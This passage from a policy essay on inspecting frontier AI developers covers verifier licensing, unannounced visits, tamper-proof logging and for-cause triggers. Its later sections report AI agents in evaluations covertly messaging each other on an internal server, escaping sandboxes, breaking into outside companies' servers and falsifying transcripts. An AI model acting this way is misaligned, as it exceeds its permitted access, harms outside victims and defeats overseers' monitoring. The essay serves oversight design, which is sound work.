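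These are good arguments for using private experts, but they don't show that developers should select them. King is probably right that no developer would want a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, but many would also avoid one known to be strict. Stein and colleagues list leniency as a typical weakness of auditors selected by the client, because these auditors hope to be hired again.

Competition works best when buyers can see the quality of what they bought, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal it. Suppose two verifiers have three clients each, and each client's chance of a catastrophe per year is 1 percent with the careful verifier and 2 percent with the careless one. After ten years, the careful verifier has a 74 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 55 percent chance. The Under Secretary could learn very little from a decade of results about which verifier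 was careful.

Lawsuits would do little to fill the gap. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A negligent verifier would owe nothing for a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms could insure against such a claim. But the bill also sets no fine for a verifier that knowingly misleads the government, although developers that break the assessment rules face up to $1 million per violation per day. A bad verifier therefore mainly risks losing its license.

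Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill requires neither truly independent verification nor records made at the time of the events. Changing who pays the verifier would not fix the second problem, because the verifier still could not examine records that were never kept.

Congress could bring the bill closer to the Gujarat arrangement while keeping the market. The bill already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. If these orders were made at random, they would work like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. If officials rechecked one assessment in five, a verifier that wrote six lenient reports a year would have a 74 percent chance of facing at least one recheck. A different verifier or a public team would have to do the recheck, which the bill doesn't require. Congress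 would need to amend the bill to add random assignment and central payment.

### Boeing's checks on itself

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates even further, letting Boeing employees do some of its certification work. They act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them. The arrangement saves the agency from hiring thousands of engineers, and the people who designed a system usually understand it best.

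Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had pressured some of its employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and that FAA officials had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in the crashes. The FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX.

The FAA still relied heavily on Boeing's own quality system in the factories. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA sent in a team for six weeks. *The New York Times* reported that the team made 89 checks of the plane's production and that Boeing failed 33 (37 percent). Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, failed 7 out of 13. In one check, FAA staff saw Spirit mechanics use a hotel key card to test a door seal.

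Some of the failures concerned missing or unclear instructions and didn't necessarily make an aircraft unsafe, but they suggest how much the earlier oversight had missed. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had concentrated on paperwork audits at the expense of inspections. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories.

The FAA has since alleged further pressure on the delegated staff. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the agency, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague doing delegated work to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule, although the colleague had judged that the plane didn't meet the standards.

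Stein and colleagues count aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved. That is true on paper, but the regulator delegates some of the checking to Boeing's own staff, so a law that names a public inspector may not show who does the work. An AI authority could end up relying on developers in the same way if it had the right to run white-box tests but always accepted the developer's results. Licensed verifiers would at least be more independent than Boeing's delegated staff, because they would work for a separate firm.

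### The staff available

Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing advanced AI could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States, though they call this a rough first approximation, based partly on other industries. Existing bodies are smaller than that or have other work to do.

The European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Only one of the office's units is devoted to AI safety, and others fund research or promote the use of AI. The UK AI Security Institute reported about £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff that year, which probably makes it the strongest public testing body. But it tests models by agreement and has no statutory power to enter a company. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has $15 million, less than a fifth of the UK institute's budget, and King points out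 that it also has no regulatory authority.

An earlier draft of the federal bill would have authorized $100 million a year for the American center through fiscal year 2029 and given it a role in supervising verifiers. The July version leaves the center out. King thinks Congress should still invest heavily in it, so that government and industry have shared, respected ways of measuring models.

Licensing verifiers would let the government employ fewer people, but those people would need just as much skill. Officials must understand the tests well enough to spot a weak one before they can find every element of a verifier's plan adequate. The government would be competing with verifiers and developers for the same small group of experts, while offering lower pay. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on how many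 verifiers hold licenses, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are, but it doesn't require the same report on the officials who supervise them.

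## Announced and unannounced visits: the evidence

An authority with few inspectors needs to learn as much as possible from each visit, and it can change how much notice it gives without hiring anyone. Developers will always know about an Illinois audit in advance because they book it themselves. Brundage and colleagues include short-notice visits only at the highest of their four assurance levels.

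Inspectors can have a legitimate reason to give notice. If they arrive unannounced, the engineer who ran the tests may be on holiday, and nobody else may know where the logs are. The FDA rarely gives American factories notice, but it announces some domestic visits so that the right records and staff will be there.

The same weeks also let a company rehearse answers, fix faults or hide things. Fixing a fault because inspectors are coming is still useful, but the inspectors can't tell how long the fault had been there, and the company may let it return after they leave.

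### Foreign drug factories

For a long time, FDA inspectors almost always arrived unannounced at American drug factories but gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice. The Government Accountability Office warned that this may have let foreign manufacturers fix problems before inspectors saw them. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* that no law required the notice. It was convenient, though, because investigators based in the United States could need several months to get visas and arrange travel.

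Between January 2014 and August 2015, the FDA cut its notice of factory inspections in India to one business day or less. Members of a congressional committee later called this a success because it had exposed widespread violations, including falsified quality records. But they also wrote, in a letter quoted in Madhyamam's *Concerns raised by US Congress panel over effectiveness of FDA inspections*, that the FDA had chosen factories it already believed had significant problems. Inspectors would probably have found many violations there even with more notice, so the results don't show how much the short notice contributed. GAO reports that the FDA ended the initiative partly because the agency lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for evaluating it.

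The FDA designed its next attempt more carefully. In March 2022 it began a pilot in India and China that compares visits on 72 hours' notice or less with visits announced at least eight weeks ahead, and it plans about 250 of each. By May 2024 it had started 110 short-notice visits and 32 long-notice ones, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), and officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years.

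The pilot has shown some drawbacks of unannounced visits. Inspectors found one Indian factory out of business, and staff at another told them it wasn't ready for inspection. Twice they found another country's inspectors already on site. For safety, the FDA also decided to send two investigators on each unannounced visit, although most of its earlier inspections had used one.

In May 2025, six months after GAO published that timetable, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced visits abroad anyway. It said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign firms were told in advance. Firms given several weeks' notice clearly don't hide everything. But foreign and domestic factories differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much the notice helped firms hide.

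Miller and Zeta's *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* reports that the unannounced share of inspections by the FDA's India office rose from 47 percent in fiscal year 2025 to 87 percent in the first part of fiscal year 2026. The China office's share rose from 19 to 61 percent. The paper doesn't report whether the inspectors found more problems.

### A trial in Danish hospitals

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct evidence on advance notice, a randomized trial in Danish public hospitals. The hospitals had regular announced inspections, and doctors complained that preparing for them took time away from patients. The accrediting body wanted to know whether to switch to unannounced inspections.

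Twenty-three of the country's 30 public hospitals took part. The researchers told each hospital when inspectors would meet its managers to report their findings, and let it assume that the inspection would take place in the two days before the meeting. Inspectors visited 11 randomly chosen hospitals during those two days and the other 12 about three months earlier. Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked the hospitals against 113 indicators of organization, patient care and safety.

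The inspectors made 16,202 measurements. Hospitals fell short on 4.0 percent in the unannounced inspections and 3.5 percent in the announced ones. The estimated difference of 0.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −1.3 to 2.5) could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected a gap of 5 points, but the result makes a gap that large very unlikely for these hospitals.

Notice may still matter when inspection results have consequences. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed not to publish individual hospitals' results or count them toward accreditation, so managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare. They acknowledge that some managers may have done nothing. A developer facing a fine or a damaging public report would have a much stronger incentive to prepare.

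The trial also couldn't test whether the constant possibility of a surprise visit makes an organization behave better, because the hospitals in the unannounced group didn't know they were in it. But it does provide some evidence that surprise visits cause few practical problems. The inspectors reported no shortage of time, records or staff, and hospital managers and employees responded well.

### While the inspectors are in the building

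An unannounced visit is no longer a surprise once the inspectors arrive. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied what happened next at 1,984 American hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared Medicare patients admitted during the week of an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it. The two groups were similar in age, sex and reason for admission.

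Of the 244,787 patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of the 1,462,339 admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. That would mean roughly 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted in inspection weeks. The adjusted gap at major teaching hospitals was 0.38 points.

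To check whether the fall in mortality was a coincidence, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times and recalculated the change each time. The real fall was larger than 99.5 percent of the shuffled results.

Nobody knows exactly what the staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in infections or in the other safety measures they examined, including several that inspectors watch closely. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that the effect faded soon after the inspectors left. The researchers suspect that people concentrate harder when someone is watching.

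All these visits were unannounced, so the study can't show what effect advance notice would have had. It suggests that inspectors who watch people work will see better work than usual, even if they arrive without notice. Records made before the visit don't have this problem, as long as nobody has altered them.

### Effects that last

Inspections would be of limited use if companies behaved better only while inspectors were present. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms that California's safety regulator had inspected at random with 409 similar firms that it had not inspected. The firms were in high-injury industries, and the records covered 1996 to 2006.

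Injuries fell by 9.5 percent on average after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent, according to a Department of Labor review of the study. Sales, employment and firms' chances of survival didn't measurably change. The department rates the evidence as moderate because the researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator randomly selected firms. They had to find matching firms themselves, and those may have differed from the inspected ones in ways that the data didn't show.

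The same three researchers later studied a federal program that used a lottery to choose which hazardous workplaces to inspect, which allowed a randomized comparison among 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that workplaces selected by the lottery had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over the year of the inspection and the following three. The result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors reached only about 80 percent of the selected workplaces. For the workplaces they inspected, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. At $3,400 per inspection, that would be about $4,250 for each serious injury avoided.

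So inspections probably have a modest but lasting effect. One plausible reason it outlasted the effect in hospitals is that a guard bolted onto a machine stays in place, while extra concentration wears off. If that also holds for AI developers, inspectors should prefer remedies that change a system, such as automatic logging, over reminders to be careful.

More visits don't necessarily produce much more compliance. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who also ran the Gujarat auditor experiment, worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a random group of plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that these plants increased their compliance only slightly. For the experiment, the regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and the economists think too few reached the worst polluters.

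The regulator targeted its visits much more narrowly when it chose the plants itself. Half the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Using a statistical model, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about the plants. That figure comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experiment's own result, but an unannounced visit is still unlikely to achieve much if it goes to the wrong site.

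An AI authority would face this choice mainly inside each company. It could visit every frontier developer, because there are so few, but its inspectors could not check every server, team and test. Random samples would still help estimate how often a developer breaks its rules and keep the developer from guessing where inspectors will look.

### What a developer could change overnight

Inspections of AI developers have been too rare for anyone to run a trial like the Danish one, so we can only infer how these findings apply to them. The effect of advance notice probably depends on how easily the company can change the evidence and on who else has a copy.

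A developer might promise to test models with strong hacking skills only on machines cut off from the internet. If one of those machines is still connected, an engineer can disconnect it within minutes of hearing about an inspection. A manager can remove 50 people's access to the model weights almost as quickly, and staff can turn monitoring back on or replace the model running on an internal server. In each case, inspectors who arrive two weeks later and check the current settings will find everything in order.

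A large training run is much harder to hide. It uses thousands of chips for weeks, and if the developer rents them, the cloud provider has its own usage logs and bills, which the developer can't edit. A company that owns its data centers controls more of the evidence, although its electricity supplier will still have meter readings.

Test transcripts fall between these extremes. The developer holds them and could delete or rewrite some, but to do so convincingly it would also have to change the backups, the summary of results and the messages in which engineers discussed them. Advance notice gives it more time to try. Some logs may also disappear without bad intent, because companies often delete old ones automatically to save storage.

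The table applies this reasoning to several checks. The ratings are judgments, not measurements.

| Check | What two weeks' notice allows | Likely loss from notice | What could replace surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test machines are offline | Closing a forbidden connection | High | A history of network settings |
| Few people can reach the weights | Removing excess access | High | Daily copies of the access list |
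| Monitoring of internal agents is on | Switching it back on | High | A continuous record that the agents can't alter |
| Tests came before the release decision | Deleting or backdating files | Medium | Copies or hashes made at the time |
| Staff followed the written procedure | Rehearsing answers | Medium | Separate interviews, checked against old messages |
| There were no hidden training runs | Little, if outsiders hold the records | Low | Cloud bills and usage logs |

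Inspectors can repeat a test of a model's capabilities with or without notice, provided the developer has kept the weights and the inspectors can confirm they have the right ones. An authority therefore has little reason to run such a test unannounced, and good reason to give the engineers time to set it up properly.

### Records in place of surprise

A surprise visit shows the state of a system on one day. Suppose a test machine is wrongly connected to the internet on one day in ten. An announced visit will miss this if the engineers close the connection first. One unannounced visit a year has a 10 percent chance of finding the machine connected. Twelve visits on unrelated days have a 72 percent chance of finding it connected at least once (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72), but that is a lot of visits to check one machine. A complete history of the machine's settings would show all 36 or so days in the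 year when it was connected, even if the inspector had announced the visit three months earlier.

For this to work, the law would have to require developers to create such records and keep them long enough for an inspector to use them. A yearly auditor can't use a record that the company deleted after 30 days. As Germer objected, the July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't require such records.

The developer also has to be unable to rewrite the records. One option is to store a copy with an outside company. Alternatively, the developer's system could send the authority a hash of the latest logs every hour, which would protect secrets better because the hash reveals nothing useful about the contents. An inspector could check the stored log against that hash months later.

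A matching hash proves only that the log hasn't changed since the developer's system sent the hash. If a model had already falsified its transcript, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, the hash would match the false version. So the model must be unable to tamper with the logging from the start, and inspectors need to check for periods when logging was off.

An authority could also set a date for interviews and tell the developer that it might copy settings and access lists at any time in the three months before them, much as the Danish inspectors came before the meeting with managers. If it had to announce everything at once, it could order the developer to stop all deletions immediately and send its current settings within the hour. Inspectors could then see any later change, and in the first interview they could ask about any connection that closed, say, 20 minutes after the notice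 arrived.

Drug regulation has a precedent for collecting records separately from a visit. Since 2012, US law has let the FDA request a manufacturer's records without going to the factory. But GAO notes that such remote reviews don't replace a routine inspection.

It is harder to surprise a software company than a factory. An FDA investigator can walk onto the production floor, but an inspector at an AI developer's office needs access to its computer systems. If the inspector has to wait two hours for a login, the company has two hours' notice. Unannounced checks would therefore depend on the authority already having working read-only accounts on the relevant systems.

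Some practices never appear in any log, such as an engineer carrying model weights on a personal drive or a team running tests on an unregistered machine. FAA staff had to be inside Spirit AeroSystems' factory to see mechanics using the hotel key card. An authority that can make only a few unannounced visits each year should probably use them to look for practices like these, and rely on protected records for the settings.

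## For-cause inspections and what triggers them

An authority that can make only a few unannounced visits a year can best choose where to go by using specific information that something is wrong. No US law in force in December 2026 lets officials carry out such a for-cause inspection of an AI developer. California is investigating OpenAI, but under its general powers. Drug and nuclear regulators have carried out for-cause inspections for decades, and the FRONTIER Act would create rough equivalents for AI developers.

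Suppose an engineer reports that a machine used for hacking tests has a working internet connection. An official would first ask whether the report is specific enough to check (which machine, which week) and whether the engineer was in a position to know. The official would then ask how much harm could follow if the report were true and how soon the evidence might disappear. If the company deletes network logs after 30 days and the connection was open 25 days ago, the official has five days to save the logs. The official can order the company to stop deleting them, ask for records or send inspectors. Before doing any of these, the official should write down the reason and the scope.

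### When the company reports itself

Companies rarely invent incidents that make them look bad, so a developer's own incident report is usually true. But a developer may fail to report an incident because it didn't notice it or decided that it fell outside the legal definition. California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, counts any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a frontier model, though it doesn't define "loss of control".

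The bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learn enough to form a reasonable belief that it has occurred. A developer could delay the start of that period by not investigating an alert. The bill also lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, but officials are required to review only developers' reports.

Company staff can also dismiss valid alerts before anyone outside sees them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company's reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and that those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Inspectors should therefore ask for the alerts that staff closed as well as the ones they reported.

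If every report brings a punishing inspection, companies will report less, and the ones with the best monitoring will suffer most. US aviation deals with this by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report accidental violations to a program run by NASA. An AI authority could similarly lower fines for companies that report promptly, while still inspecting them.

### Insiders

Employees can report things that no outside test would show. In 2005 Dinesh Thakur, a former executive at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, told the FDA that the company had fabricated test data. He was right, but the FDA took three years to act on the tip in a way that protected patients, blocking imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008. In 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges as part of a $500 million settlement.

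Insiders can also be mistaken, know only part of the story, or hold a grudge. Officials can guard against this by looking for records that would confirm or refute the claim, so a tip with a date and a machine name is more useful than a general warning about a company's culture. Employers can discourage tips with confidentiality agreements or the threat of dismissal. OpenAI once had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticizing the company, and dropped the practice in 2024 after it became public.

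California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The engineer who noticed the internet connection might have no safety role, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

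An outside evaluator such as METR isn't among the recipients that SB 53 lists. That gap became important in October 2026.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of that month. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits OpenAI had allowed to examine its records.

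OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

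The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave the reason only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR but offering no details. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) quotes Korbak's reply that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni says the company complained of too much contact with outside safety organizations and implied that its intellectual property had been leaked. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

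The fullest report, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which *Hindustan Times* reprinted from *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a leak inquiry. On September 1 a news site had published design details of OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni says investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, was the source, and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on the messaging app Signal. Some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

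Wang's case was different. Wang says the stated reason was that Wang had repeatedly opened an executive's email, using access Wang had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. Wang also says the last time was a mistake, which Wang reported immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so nobody outside the company can settle the dispute from the public statements. Deleted messages make it harder for either side to prove its case. A company is entitled to investigate leaks, and a design that a competitor could copy is a real secret. But the researchers say former colleagues have become afraid to talk to third parties, and that fear would cut off a source of tips even if OpenAI's reasons were sound. On October 31, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*,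 reported that 20 House Democrats had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

Under SB 53, the researchers might have a claim based on safety concerns they raised with managers, if those concerns met the law's standard. Their conversations with METR would help them much less. Legislators could fix this by protecting disclosures to auditors and licensed verifiers, and by requiring written rules on what staff may tell them. Korbak wants companies to write such rules. Anthropic has agreed with METR that its employees should share information except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, so its engineers at least know what they shouldn't share.

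### Auditors, outsiders and broken promises

An audit that finds problems is strong grounds for an inspection, since the auditor has already seen internal records. But the report may come late, and an auditor who wants to be rehired may soften it, as the Gujarat auditors did. In Illinois, the developer would also see the report up to 30 days before the state does, and would know which records an inspector would want. The federal assessments avoid this because officials would get the report at the same time as the developer. An auditor's complaint about blocked access should also count as a trigger, even if the audit found no problems.

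Outside researchers are most useful when others can repeat their results. But they mostly see the public product, and a developer can change it overnight or close their accounts, so researchers should save complete transcripts and record the model version and date. An authority should also ask who paid for the work, since a rival could commission a damaging study. Testers with deeper access can report problems that their own tests cause. On August 4, 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

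Anyone can compare a published safety framework with a company's visible conduct and complain about a mismatch, as the watchdog group did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Such complaints are easy to make, but they often depend on vague wording or on evidence only the company has. A developer can also loosen its framework later, so the authority should keep a dated copy of every version. Such a mismatch usually justifies a request for documents before it justifies a visit.

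### How the nuclear regulator chooses a team

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to decide how strongly to respond to events that range from a faulty pump to a near-disaster. Its incident investigation directive gives it three kinds of team, as the NRC sets out:

- A **special inspection** is the smallest response. The agency's regional office normally runs it.
- An **augmented inspection team** adds specialists from headquarters or other regions.
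- An **incident investigation team** handles the most serious events. It reports to the agency's top staff official, and its members must not have had significant involvement with the plant, because the agency's own oversight may be part of the problem.

To choose among them, staff estimate the conditional core damage probability: given what failed, how likely was it that the reactor's core would have been damaged? Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. Damage would now require the other generator to fail (1 in 100), a separate pump to fail (1 in 20) and operators to restore power too late (1 in 25). If those failures are independent, the probability is

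0.01 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000.

The NRC's long-standing bands run as follows.

| Probability of core damage, given the event | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | No additional inspection |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | No additional inspection, or a special inspection |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Special inspection or augmented team |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Augmented team or incident investigation team |
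| Above 1 in 1,000 | Incident investigation team |

The storm falls in the third band, so managers could choose either a special inspection or an augmented team. The overlap is deliberate because the estimate is rough and staff make it before they know all the facts. Guidance from the NRC (2023) also lists fixed criteria that can justify a team, either by themselves or together with the estimated probability. The bands above predate the version of that guidance chapter the NRC reissued on May 28, 2025. The new version governs wherever it differs.

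Nobody can yet calculate a comparable number for an AI incident. Engineers know how often generators fail, but no such record exists for sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers run untrusted code. The failures may not be independent either, since a model that defeats one barrier may use what it learned against the next. An AI authority could still borrow the fixed criteria. For instance, it might send a small team if a model reached the internet from a sealed test, a larger team if the model took over the company's own infrastructure, and an independent team if it broke into somebody else's.

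### How the FDA records what it finds

The FDA sorts drug factory inspections by purpose. Surveillance inspections are routine, and the agency schedules them according to risk. Pre-approval inspections check whether a factory can make a drug awaiting approval and whether the data in the application are authentic. For-cause inspections investigate a specific problem, such as a complaint or a cluster of side effects. Follow-up inspections check whether a company has fixed problems found in an earlier inspection.

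Some triggers are reports from the companies themselves. Makers of approved drugs must alert the FDA within three working days of learning about certain serious defects, such as contamination or a label on the wrong product.

At the end of a visit, investigators who have seen possible violations list them on Form 483 and go through it with the factory's managers. The form records observations and isn't the agency's final judgment. A company that replies within 15 business days can expect the FDA to consider its answer before deciding on a warning letter. The agency then puts the inspection in one of three classes:

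- **No action indicated** means the investigators found nothing objectionable, or nothing that justifies further action.
- **Voluntary action indicated** means they found problems, but not serious enough for the agency to take formal action.
- **Official action indicated** means the agency should act, for example by sending a warning letter, blocking imports or withholding approval of drugs made at the site.

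(Companies that refuse an inspection face separate penalties.)

Much of this would suit AI developers. Inspectors could give the developer a form stating that test machine 14 was connected to the internet on 36 days, and the developer could correct any factual mistake before anyone decided whether to punish it. But 15 business days is a long time to wait for a reply if the model is still running, so an AI authority would need the power to order a pause in the meantime.

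### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The nearest equivalent to a for-cause inspection by officials in the July text of the federal bill is the ad hoc assessment, which the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order at any time from a very large developer or a licensed verifier. The Under Secretary wouldn't need evidence of a violation, and could use the assessment to check an earlier finding, see whether the developer had made recommended corrections, or monitor a significant change in risk, including after an incident. The bill sets no deadline for starting or finishing the assessment and doesn't expressly require the developer to preserve evidence in the meantime.

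Verifiers would also have to report between scheduled assessments, filing a supplemental report within seven days of determining that their earlier finding of acceptable risk is no longer valid, that the corrections they recommended are no longer enough, or that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate.

Suppose it makes that determination on March 1. The report must reach the developer and the Under Secretary by March 8. The developer then has until March 15 to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier has seven days from receiving the response to judge it. The Under Secretary must receive the developer's response and the verifier's opinion by March 29, four weeks after the determination.

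If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

Both deadlines run from when the verifier reaches a conclusion, so a nervous verifier could put off reporting by continuing to study the evidence. It would be safer to set a deadline that runs from when the verifier receives credible information, and to require a short preliminary notice. These duties also cover only the very largest developers, so the auditors who check smaller developers' compliance each year would have no duty to report between audits.

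### OpenAI, May to July 2026

The Hugging Face attack shows that there may be many chances to intervene. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report trace the attack to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. By May 26 they had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around that time, but the leaders who handled the later response didn't know about the notes or understand their significance.

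On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The server failed on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, closed some of the holes and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

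Agents were back on the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

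The company had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but hadn't run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

| Date | Possible trigger | What an inspector would have needed within days |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A tip from the team that saw the agents | The team's messages; a list of other runs using the same server |
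| June 27 | An incident report | Network logs; the reasons for letting the run continue |
| July 5 | An incident report | A copy of the server before the rebuild; authority to pause the evaluations |
| July 16 | A report from the victim | Hugging Face's evidence, to compare with developers' logs |
| July 20 | An incident report | The model weights, full transcripts, and copies of machines before staff wiped them |

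If the federal bill had been law and OpenAI had treated the June 27 alert as a loss of control, its report would have been due on June 30, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff saw no need to stop the run, so they probably would not have classified the alert that way. The administrator-level takeover they found on July 5 is a stronger case for a loss of control, and a report on it would have been due on July 8, the day the agents got back onto the internet.

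OpenAI preserved the compromised server's storage on July 5 and later isolated the weights of the models involved. An inspector would have wanted the power to require both steps. Responders also have to remove intruders quickly, which can destroy evidence, so the practical solution is to copy a machine before cleaning it.

One incident can also prompt questions about others. The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, it said that in a separate case it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An inspector would have asked whether the two sandboxes shared a weakness.

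### Anthropic, January to August 2026

Anthropic had no such series of internal alerts about its incidents. It began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23 because of OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped its hacking evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything. It published its account on July 30.

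In each case, an outside testing partner had built the environment, and the instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

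The review of 141,006 test runs missed an incident in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic first learned of it about seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

None of the usual triggers would have worked before July 21, because the company couldn't report what it hadn't seen and the victims it reached were unaware. The only trigger was another developer's disclosure. This is a good reason to let an authority put the same questions to every developer after a serious incident at one of them, without having to suspect each one individually. In this case, the authority might have asked who had run hacking tests since January, whether anyone had checked that the test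 networks were sealed, and who had read the transcripts.

An inspector would have needed the full transcripts, rather than a summary, and the partner's network settings within days. The authority's powers would therefore have to reach contractors as well as developers. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what people intend. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In July, it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. An inspector who closed the case based on the July explanation would have fixed a network setting and missed the models' reckless behavior.

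The European Commission has since asked both companies about the incidents and plans formal proceedings, Bloomberg reports.

### How much suspicion is enough

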